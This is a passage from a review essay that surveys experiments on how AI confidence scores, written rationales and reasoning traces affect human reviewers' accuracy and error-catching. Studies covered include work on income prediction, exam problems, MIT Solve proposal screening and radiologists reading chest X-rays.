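The best early evidence for disclosure comes from Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. They thought earlier results were mixed partly because nobody had checked the quality of the scores. Their 445 participants judged people's incomes, credit risk or school results with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction alone made participants much more accurate. Adding the uncertainty raised accuracy a little more, though the gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants who saw the uncertainty also had confidence in their own decisions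 that most closely matched their accuracy, and they took no longer to decide. In a second experiment, 600 people did about equally well whether they saw the uncertainty as a needle or as dots, and whether it was a single value or a range.

The scores were unusually good because the researchers used the right answers to make sure that the scores separated right predictions from wrong ones, a procedure they say would be "reckless and naive" in a working system. The experiment is a fair test of what good scores can do for people, but it doesn't show how often designers can supply them. Also, the gain is in overall accuracy, which can rise while the catch rate falls, as in the example above.

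Marusich and colleagues used AIs that nearly all participants failed to beat. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 people sorted 192 blurred images into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was worse than an average person, about as good, or better. Some participants saw only the AI's top answer, while the others saw the categories shaded green, darker where the AI was more confident.

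| The AI compared with people | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| About equal | 41% higher | No significant change |
| Better | 30% lower | 14% higher |

For someone who would be right 80% of the time without the confidence display, these odds mean about 75% with the worst AI and 82% with the best. In the middle row, as in Zhang and colleagues' result, people followed the AI more but were not right more often. With the best AI, people switched less and did better. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that when the AI was unsure, the scores let confident participants keep their own answer instead of deferring to an AI they knew to be good.

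The worst AI also had the worst calibration, so the experiment doesn't show whether its low accuracy or its misleading scores caused the harm. The display also shades several categories, which gives people alternatives to consider as well as a level of confidence, and a weak AI's alternatives may distract them. The researchers advise hiding scores that are badly calibrated.

People may learn to correct for bad confidence scores if they get feedback. In an experiment in Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people saw an AI's claim about which colour of dots was most numerous, along with its confidence score, and judged whether the claim was right. The dots were equal in number, so participants could rely only on the score. After each trial, they learned whether the claim was right. With an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials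 and 19% in the last ten. By the end, participants judged 86 to 88% of claims correctly, whether the scores were overconfident, underconfident or standard.

Learning was harder when the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the participants in this group still hadn't properly learned this pattern by the last 20 trials.

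This is a point in favour of disclosure, since a score can be useful without being perfectly calibrated. But Li and Steyvers made the task easy to learn. Their scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants also saw plenty of errors, because half of the AI's answers were wrong. A reviewer whose AI is wrong 12% of the time sees far fewer errors and may never find out about the ones they miss. A reviewer who learns from experience to read "95%" as "85%" still doesn't learn which of the verdicts scored at 95% are wrong.

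### What happens to reviewers' own certainty

The AI's confidence can also affect how sure reviewers are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 120 income predictions in three stages of 40. Participants worked alone, then with an AI, then alone again, and stated each time how sure they were of their own answer. The AI was right on 80% of its records, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants working alone were about 64% accurate.

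In the second stage, people's average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's. Some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, while many others became surer. Once the AI was gone, the gap widened slightly but was still smaller than at the start. People's accuracy did not change significantly.

Participants always stated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer to the same record. The AI's influence on their confidence must therefore have carried over from earlier records, and delayed disclosure did not prevent it. This influence did not differ significantly between people who used the AI as an adviser, worked with it as an equal, or only watched it decide. But among people who learned after each record whether they had been right, confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

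The shift towards the AI's confidence made most participants more overconfident, because 201 of the 270 were already more confident in the second stage than their accuracy justified, but less confident than the AI. In the first stage, more confident participants also tended to be more accurate. This link disappeared in the later stages, but it was weak to begin with (a correlation of 0.17), and a drop of this size could be chance. A bigger limitation is that no group worked with the AI's verdicts alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift was due to the scores and how much to working with an AI at all.

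*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some support. It reports that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (5.5 to 5.7). Some of this difference probably arises because the cases an AI is certain about are often easy for people too.

The effect matters most where a reviewer's certainty determines what happens next. Suppose a company sends a case to a senior colleague whenever the reviewer is less than 70% sure. On 100 difficult cases, a reviewer reports being 68% sure of each and is right on 68. All 100 go to the senior colleague, including the 32 mistakes. After some weeks working beside an AI that usually reports 90% confidence, the reviewer feels 72% sure of such cases but is no more accurate. Now none of the 100 goes to the senior colleague, and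 the 32 mistakes remain uncorrected. The company might well mistake the drop in escalations for an improvement.

Li and colleagues tested a rule of this general kind. In the version where people and the AI worked as equals, the system used the answer from whichever was more confident. Joint decisions were less accurate the worse people's confidence matched their own accuracy (a correlation of −0.43). Since feedback weakened the shift, a company could mix in cases with known answers and tell reviewers how they did on them. It could also use those cases to track how often each reviewer is right when they say they are 70% sure, which would help it notice if the threshold has stopped working.

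## Experiments on showing the AI's reasons

A rationale might show a reviewer where the AI's mistake is, whereas a confidence score can only indicate that the verdict may be wrong. By 2021 several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) pointed out that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better than people using its help. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's predictions and highlighted words, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, an explanation that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot the AI's mistakes.

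Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people would gain nothing by copying the AI. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). For the reviews, they earned a small amount for each correct decision and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%. Nobody could earn the bonus by copying the AI, because it was right only 84% of the time.

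| Task | Questions | People alone, in pilot tests | AI | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's verdict and confidence score, and most also saw a rationale. On the reviews, one display used LIME to highlight the words that favoured the verdict, and another also highlighted the words that favoured the opposite verdict in a second colour. An adaptive display showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89%. One group saw highlights that a researcher had picked by hand. No program could produce reasonable rationales for the LSAT questions, so the researchers condensed the explanations in a preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so the researchers wrote supporting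 arguments for the rest in the same concise tone. Around 100 participants saw each display.

People who saw the AI's verdict and score were more accurate than people or the AI working alone. On the beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time in the main experiment, the AI 84%, and participants with the verdict and score 89%. Participants who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. None of the rationales significantly improved accuracy on the other tasks either, and the hand-picked highlights did no better than the automatic ones.

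These flat averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, a rationale for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the highlights did 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only the verdict and score. Later papers usually cite this experiment as showing that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, but this held on only two of the three tasks.

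Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews, so participants learned to discount its advice. Thirty per cent of the book group said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% of the beer group and 11% of the LSAT group. But the researchers also report that the AI's errors and people's errors overlapped most on the book reviews, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

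Every participant in a task saw the same questions, so the results for wrong verdicts come from just eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. A hundred people per group is enough to measure how people respond to those 23 mistakes, but other mistakes might give a different result. Because the AI made so few mistakes, overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how often people catch them. If highlights led a participant to misjudge one more of the eight beer reviews that the AI got wrong and one fewer of the 42 it got right, their total score would stay the same while their catch rate fell by 12.5 percentage points.

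Participants' comments suggest how highlights can pass the AI's mistakes on to readers without persuading them. In a sample of these comments, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 29 had used them to read faster. A reader who skims the highlighted words reads the part of the text that favours the AI's verdict. If a review begins with praise and ends with criticism, and the AI highlights the praise, the reader may miss the criticism.

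Highlighting both sides made people agree less often with the AI's low-confidence verdicts, but it did not improve their accuracy. In each set of reviews, 18 of the 25 low-confidence verdicts were correct, so people who became more suspicious of all of them were more likely to reject a correct verdict than a wrong one.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in a fluent paragraph, which is less crude than highlighting words. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such paragraphs help, and whether they do more harm as they become more persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. It was right in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases. The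 researchers used separate prompts to get plain, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. The 320 participants saw the prediction alone or with one kind of explanation, with 40 people assigned to each display on each task. Each participant made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was right.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately. Neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Only the neutral explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often than they did when shown its prediction alone. The increase was a little smaller and not significant with the persuasive text, and it shrank further with the extremely persuasive text, whose exaggerated language may have put people off. That version also made people slower to decide,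 even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

To understand why people followed the AI more without becoming more accurate, Marusich and colleagues analyzed the AI's right and wrong predictions separately. With the prediction alone, participants showed some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. With explanations, they followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result for overall reliance.

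Overall accuracy could stay flat even if explanations make people follow the AI more often. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow its predictions 5 percentage points more often, whether they are right or wrong. In a task with two possible answers, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If people instead follow right predictions 3 points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often, accuracy does not change, and the AI and the reviewer share more errors.

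These explanations could do little to help a careful reader, because GPT-4o wrote them from the same table participants saw, and nothing in the table settles whether a particular student passed. An explanation for a factual question, by contrast, can mention facts that the reader knows or can look up. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 308 people on factual questions. Explanations again made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

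The result for inconsistencies somewhat weakens the case for withholding explanations, because a reader can notice that an explanation contradicts itself without knowing the answer, and withholding it removes that warning. More polished explanations are not necessarily safer. If a developer trained a model to write consistently without making its answers more accurate, reviewers would lose one of the few signs that an answer was wrong.

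### Reviewers who cannot solve the problem

Palod and colleagues wanted to study reviewers who have little to go on except the AI's output, unlike people answering general-knowledge questions, who can draw on what they know. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the language of school mathematics, physics and chemistry, and gave them problems from a notoriously hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek's R1, a model whose reasoning trace is public, supplied the answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

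The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separate explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote the explanations and the arguments afterward. For the explanations, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even if it wasn't.

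The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The last two show discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), the measures introduced earlier, calculated by counting accepted right answers as hits and accepted wrong answers as false alarms.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
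| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance regardless of whether the answer is right, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. (Another table in the paper implies slightly different rates, with acceptance of wrong answers rising from about 53% to 55%.) People who saw the trace were more willing to accept answers, as the lower value of c indicates, but they also told right from wrong better than people who saw only the answer. The one-sided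 explanation fits the abstract's description better because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, though it raised acceptance of right ones by nearly 14.

Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer, higher than in any group that saw a rationale. It was 41.9% with the full trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. They attribute the high figure in the answer-only group to participants' lack of knowledge. That is plausible, but it means rationales reduced false trust among people who lacked the knowledge to judge the answers without them.

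All these comparisons are rough because each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments. A gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and somewhat larger gaps could be too, since each person made four of the judgments. The 7-point drop in accepted errors with two-sided arguments is therefore promising, but needs a larger experiment to test it. The evidence that traces made people accept more right answers is only slightly stronger.

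If we take the rates at face value, the best display depends on whether the reviewer's main job is to catch errors or to avoid needless rejections. In a set of 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, reviewers who saw the full trace would pass 54 of the wrong answers and reject 225 of the right ones. Those who saw arguments for and against would pass 47 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones, and those who saw the answer alone would pass 54 and reject 356. In practice, reviewers who knew that the AI was usually right would probably accept more answers under every display. An organisation that puts catching errors first might choose the two-sided display, and one that wants to avoid needless rejections might choose the trace, but neither would gain from withholding reasons from these reviewers.

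Independence is least useful when reviewers can't judge the answers well on their own. Participants who saw no reasons accepted right and wrong answers almost equally often. No rationale could have influenced them, but their judgments were little better than chance, and a second check of that quality adds little to the AI's answer.

The results differed for people who understood the problem. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

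| Familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | One-sided | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer at once | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best without reasons, and some of them may have abandoned correct judgments after seeing the full trace or the two-sided arguments. However, the numbers in the top row are small, and these people, unlike the others, had recorded their own answer first. The pattern fits the idea that withholding a rationale suits reviewers who can reach an answer by themselves, but that others may need it.

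The two-sided display has its own weakness. In one example from the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer were mostly general mistakes someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, forgetting a factor of one half or getting a sign wrong. None of them was in the solution. A model that must always argue against an answer will produce objections to right answers too, and a reader who can't check the integral has to judge which list sounds more serious. The comparison of partial displays below describes experiments on AI oversight that have tried two-sided arguments in other forms.

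### When a rationale makes checking cheap

In most of these experiments, the rationale gave people no easy way to check whether the answer was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that this explains many of the disappointing results. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and often decide that checking isn't worth it, so they follow the advice even when it is wrong.

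A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer earns 25 cents for a correct judgment, would otherwise accept the AI's verdict, and values a minute of effort at 15 cents. If the AI is wrong 12% of the time, even a perfect check is worth only 0.12 × 25 = 3 cents, so the reviewer should skip any check that takes longer than 12 seconds. If the AI is wrong half the time, the limit is 50 seconds. For a verdict with a confidence score of 95%, the limit is 5 seconds. The more accurate the AI is, the faster an explanation has to make checking for it to be worth the reviewer's effort.

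Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because a solution can be hard to find but easy to check. If an explanation draws a path to the proposed exit, a person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The researchers varied how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much people earned. All three affected over-reliance, and explanations reduced it when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided.

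This is the best experimental evidence against a general policy of hiding rationales. It also shows how a rationale can make a reviewer's errors less dependent on the AI's. A reviewer who sees the AI's path cross a wall will reject it however sure the AI is, because the reviewer is checking the path against the maze, which the AI cannot change.

Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, turned the point into a general theory. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that whether it describes how the AI reached the answer matters much less. They add that most decision tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, so they expect explanations to help only rarely.

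The theory explains much of the evidence. An explanation of why GPT-4o predicts that a student will pass cannot prove that the student did pass. Highlighting a phrase in a book review shows which words favour the verdict, but the reader must still read the rest to know whether those words are representative. A worked solution to a physics problem allows more checking, but only by someone who can follow the steps.

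The theory becomes circular if any explanation that worked is called verifiable and any that failed is called unverifiable. The maze studies avoid this because the researchers deliberately varied how hard checking was, which most other studies did not do. One result from Palod's experiment is also hard to reconcile with the strict version of the theory. Participants who said they could not solve the problems judged more accurately with the trace than without it (58.9% against 46.7%), although they could hardly have verified the whole solution.

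Participants may have noticed some signs that an answer was wrong. After each problem, they said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and their judgments were right 67% of the time because most of these answers were wrong. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and were right 56% of the time. Finding the reasoning helpful was therefore poor evidence that the answer was correct.

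Checking a rationale also doesn't always check the verdict. A line drawn through a maze shows the whole solution, so a person who finds no fault in it can be sure it reaches the exit. But a reader could confirm every sentence in the strawberry rationale without learning that the vitamin content varies widely. How much a rationale protects against shared errors therefore depends on which flaws readers notice.

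### Which flaws readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in 400 social scenarios was morally acceptable, and planted flaws in some of it. Each scenario had an image and a text. Each flaw was a missing necessary step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

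Participants flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact examples, so some who flagged an omission were probably suspicious without having found the gap. An omission is harder to spot than a contradiction because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating. Yet omissions were the most common flaw when the researchers examined ordinary reasoning from six models that handle images and text.

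Park and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by rewriting the same reasoning with words such as "definitely" or "possibly". Participants flagged errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47% of the neutral ones and about 50% of the hedged ones. These rates include the intact examples, but the effect was statistically significant and appeared to be largest for omissions. Participants' agreement with the verdict and their stated trust barely changed. A confidently worded rationale can thus act like a high confidence score even if the interface displays no number.

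People who missed a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who read intact reasoning (4.08 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale). People who noticed a flaw agreed less (3.30). Noticing flaws may lower agreement, or people who already agree may look less carefully, and the experiment doesn't show which. Every participant also answered a direct question about errors, which reviewers in ordinary work may not ask themselves. Because moral verdicts have no certain answer, the study measured agreement and trust, not whether people accepted wrong decisions.

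When Park and colleagues gave the flawed reasoning to six AI models, the models too were worst at spotting omissions. They caught 30 to 68% of omissions, compared with 70 to 94% of contradictions. Prompting a model to look specifically for missing steps raised the share of omissions it caught to 90%, but it then also flagged half of the intact examples. If an organisation added one of these models to its human reviewers, both might miss the same omissions.

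The format of a reasoning trace affects how well people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people examine traces in six formats. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the traces, and some contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound traces. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, they located 57% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19% of the sound traces. When it split the problem into smaller questions, they located 90.5% of the errors but wrongly flagged 21% of the sound traces.

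Participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results. The plan was the most popular format overall, and most votes for the best aid to critical evaluation went to the smaller questions, even though these produced the most false alarms. Each person judged only one trace in each format for errors, so some of these rates differ by only a handful of responses. Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and then planted the errors. Their study therefore shows how easily people can find a wrong step, but not whether they would accept a wrong answer that the model reached by itself.

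Explanations that point to the question itself may be easier to use. In a study by Gor and colleagues, quiz players answered before they saw the AI's suggestions. Players switched away from wrong answers 12% more when the explanations cited specific clues. The study also compared which features of explanations predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that players would choose its answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were strong signs that the AI was right, but players responded more to surface features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Use of evidence from the question was the only leading feature that predicted both.

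Quiz players who started with a right answer switched to a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases, but in more than 10% when both of their AI teammates agreed on the same wrong answer. Explanations seem to have changed few answers. When teams revised an answer, they cited agreement among the AIs 55% of the time and the explanations 4% of the time. The players were experts who had already committed to an answer, so their low over-reliance may be due more to their expertise and prior commitment than to the explanations. The study also observed existing AI agents and did not assign explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways or may have cited them on easier questions.

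### Averages over many experiments

Two meta-analyses have pooled studies like these. In one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with an AI and its explanations than they did alone. But adding explanations made no significant difference compared with showing only the AI's predictions. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the explanations, since predictions alone may bring the same benefit.

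*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly affect the result. The result depended more on the kind of task and on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone.

Reviewers who see rationales and scores can catch fewer of the AI's mistakes while their overall accuracy stays the same. A pooled analysis of accuracy would then show no effect, so these results do not establish that rationales and scores are harmless.

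A second problem is that averaging over tasks can hide opposite effects. An explanation that people can check, such as a path through a maze, may have the opposite effect on over-reliance from a persuasive paragraph that they can't check. If one lowers the catch rate by 10 points and the other raises it by 10, the average effect is zero, which doesn't help a designer choose between them. The average also depends on the mix of experiments. Where the AI is much more accurate than the participants, a display that only encourages agreement raises accuracy, so an analysis dominated by such experiments would make that display look beneficial.

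Vaccaro and colleagues' result for explanations is further limited because it rests partly on comparing experiments that showed explanations with experiments that didn't. Those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Random assignment within one experiment removes such differences.

A pooled analysis of whether rationales make errors less independent would need each experiment's results with and without the rationale, reported separately for right and wrong AI answers. Berger and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong answers in ten datasets, but they measured the effect of receiving advice, not of adding reasons to it. The analysis would also need a measure of how easily people could check each answer, which few experiments have recorded.

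## Experiments with professional reviewers

Professionals should be harder to mislead than the volunteers in most of these experiments. A radiologist has read thousands of X-rays and often knows something about the patient that the AI does not, and can use that knowledge to check the AI's answer. But experts disagree about many cases in professional work, and a reviewer with a long queue has little time to check anything. Experiments in start-up funding and hospital medicine have tested how much expertise protects reviewers from being misled.

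### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly contests for social ventures. Its staff begin by screening out about half of the applications. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this first step, using 48 proposals drawn at random from the 531 entries to a health equity contest. A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were fairly factual, such as whether the venture had at least a prototype. MIT Solve's screeners regarded the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

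OpenAI's GPT-4 judged every proposal on each criterion, with examples of MIT Solve's past decisions in its prompt, and wrote a rationale of about 200 words for each judgment. It recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions. Each person worked in two of three conditions: without the AI's recommendations, with its verdicts alone, or with its verdicts and rationales. Everyone could read the full proposals, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. Only 72 evaluators were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students.

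The table shows how often evaluators made the decision that GPT-4 recommended. The figures for the two kinds of rejection come from the draft's estimates of each display's effect.

| | No AI advice | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejection on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
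| AI recommended rejection on matters of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The verdict alone accounts for most of the increase in agreement. The rationale increased agreement further only where GPT-4 had rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion. This fits the theory that explanations help only when people can verify them. An evaluator who reads that a venture has no prototype can look for one in the application, but can't check there whether a proposal deserves an outside reviewer's time, so a well-written argument can have more influence.

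The AI's advice shifted the decisions of the 72 experts about as much as those of the students, although with so few experts the study could have missed a moderate difference. The experts also knew MIT Solve's way of working, but not necessarily the medicine behind the proposals.

More agreement with the AI is an improvement only if the AI is right, and the research team has changed its emphasis on this point. The 2024 draft mainly reported that AI advice made evaluators stricter. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of that draft by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, called the rationales particularly effective because people followed them more. But the draft's supplementary analysis, which used outside judges' ratings of the proposals, found that people who saw only the verdicts chose better proposals than either of the other groups.

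Later accounts of the experiment lead with this result. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that AI verdicts led to better decisions than no advice, with or without rationales. Adding rationales did not improve decisions further, although people complied more with advice that included them. They also warn that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, published by the consultancy Okoone in August 2026, is less favourable to rationales. It says that the verdicts alone brought people's decisions closer to four experts' judgments and that adding rationales removed this improvement. People with rationales let through fewer poor proposals but rejected more good ones. The accounts differ on whether people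 with rationales still did better than people without AI advice, but none found that rationales improved on the verdict alone.

In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave rough figures for how often evaluators overrode the AI's mistakes. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal that experts rated highly, evaluators overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the verdict and 40% of the time if they also saw the rationale.

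This matters more because MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application separately, and they confer only if they disagree. If both accept the AI's rejection of a good proposal, it is rejected without discussion. Suppose the two make their mistakes independently. If each has a 20% chance of accepting the AI's rejection, both accept it 4% of the time. If the rationale raises each person's chance to 60%, both accept it 36% of the time. The true figures would probably be higher in both cases because some good proposals are harder to recognise than others.

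The drop from 80% to 40% probably comes from only a few proposals. Evaluators overrode about 40% of GPT-4's rejections overall when they saw only the verdict and 35% when they also saw the rationale. If an eighth of the rejections were wrong, or three or four of the 28 proposals, a 40-point drop on those would account for the whole 5-point difference. If more were wrong, evaluators who saw rationales must have overridden correct rejections more often than those who saw only the verdict, and Okoone's account implies the opposite.

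These rejections also may not have been mistakes. The experts rated how good the proposals were, while the evaluators had to apply MIT Solve's criteria. A very good idea without a prototype might earn a high rating and still fail the screening. Anyone who overrode the AI's correct rejection of such a proposal would have misapplied the criteria.

In the 2025 paper, evaluators agreed with the AI more when its rationales were more persuasive and its judgments were consistent across the five criteria. Lane and colleagues think evaluators took coherence as a sign of quality. In the 2024 draft, when GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on factual criteria, evaluators who clicked more in the interface were more likely to override it. They may have found faults by looking more closely, or they may have already disagreed and gone looking for support.

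MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that the organisation has since put to use. The tool estimates how likely each proposal is to pass and labels it "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". People review the uncertain cases, which are labelled "To Review", and an experiment with radiologists suggests that people use AI output worst when it is uncertain.

### Radiologists who see the AI's probabilities

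In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. For each patient, the radiologists stated how likely various conditions were and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition but no reasons.

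The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history was information a radiologist could add.

Most participants saw each patient once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 judged the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

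To establish the correct answers, five experienced chest specialists at another hospital examined every X-ray along with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the probabilities they gave for it averaged above 50%.

By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients who had a condition above those who did not. Its AUROC was 0.85, and the best statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' probabilities would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their answers came no closer to the specialists' standard. Seeing the clinical history, however, cut the average deviation from the standard by 4%. Offering some of the radiologists bonuses for accuracy did not significantly change the results.

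The average effect was flat because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range, where it also led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also helped on cases where radiologists were unsure without it, and did harm on cases where they would have been confident that a condition was absent.

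An ideal Bayesian reviewer would not show this pattern, because extra information would not, on average, make their judgments worse. The damage here came from openly uncertain AI output, whereas the worry in most of the lay experiments described earlier was that people follow an AI when it is confidently wrong.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results by two mistakes in how radiologists combine the AI's probability with their own. They describe a radiologist's final belief with a formula that works on the logarithms of odds:

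final log odds = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: the chance that the AI gives this probability if the patient has the condition, divided by the chance that it gives the same probability if the patient doesn't. An ideal reviewer sets *b* and *d* to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that their own reading did not already contain.

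The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. Their *d* was close to 1 and their *b* was lower. This mistake wastes some of the AI's information but can't make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, an ideal reviewer would make the same change.

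Agarwal and colleagues can explain the harm only by including a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Interviewed by Krass for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring describes this as a failure to account for duplicate information.

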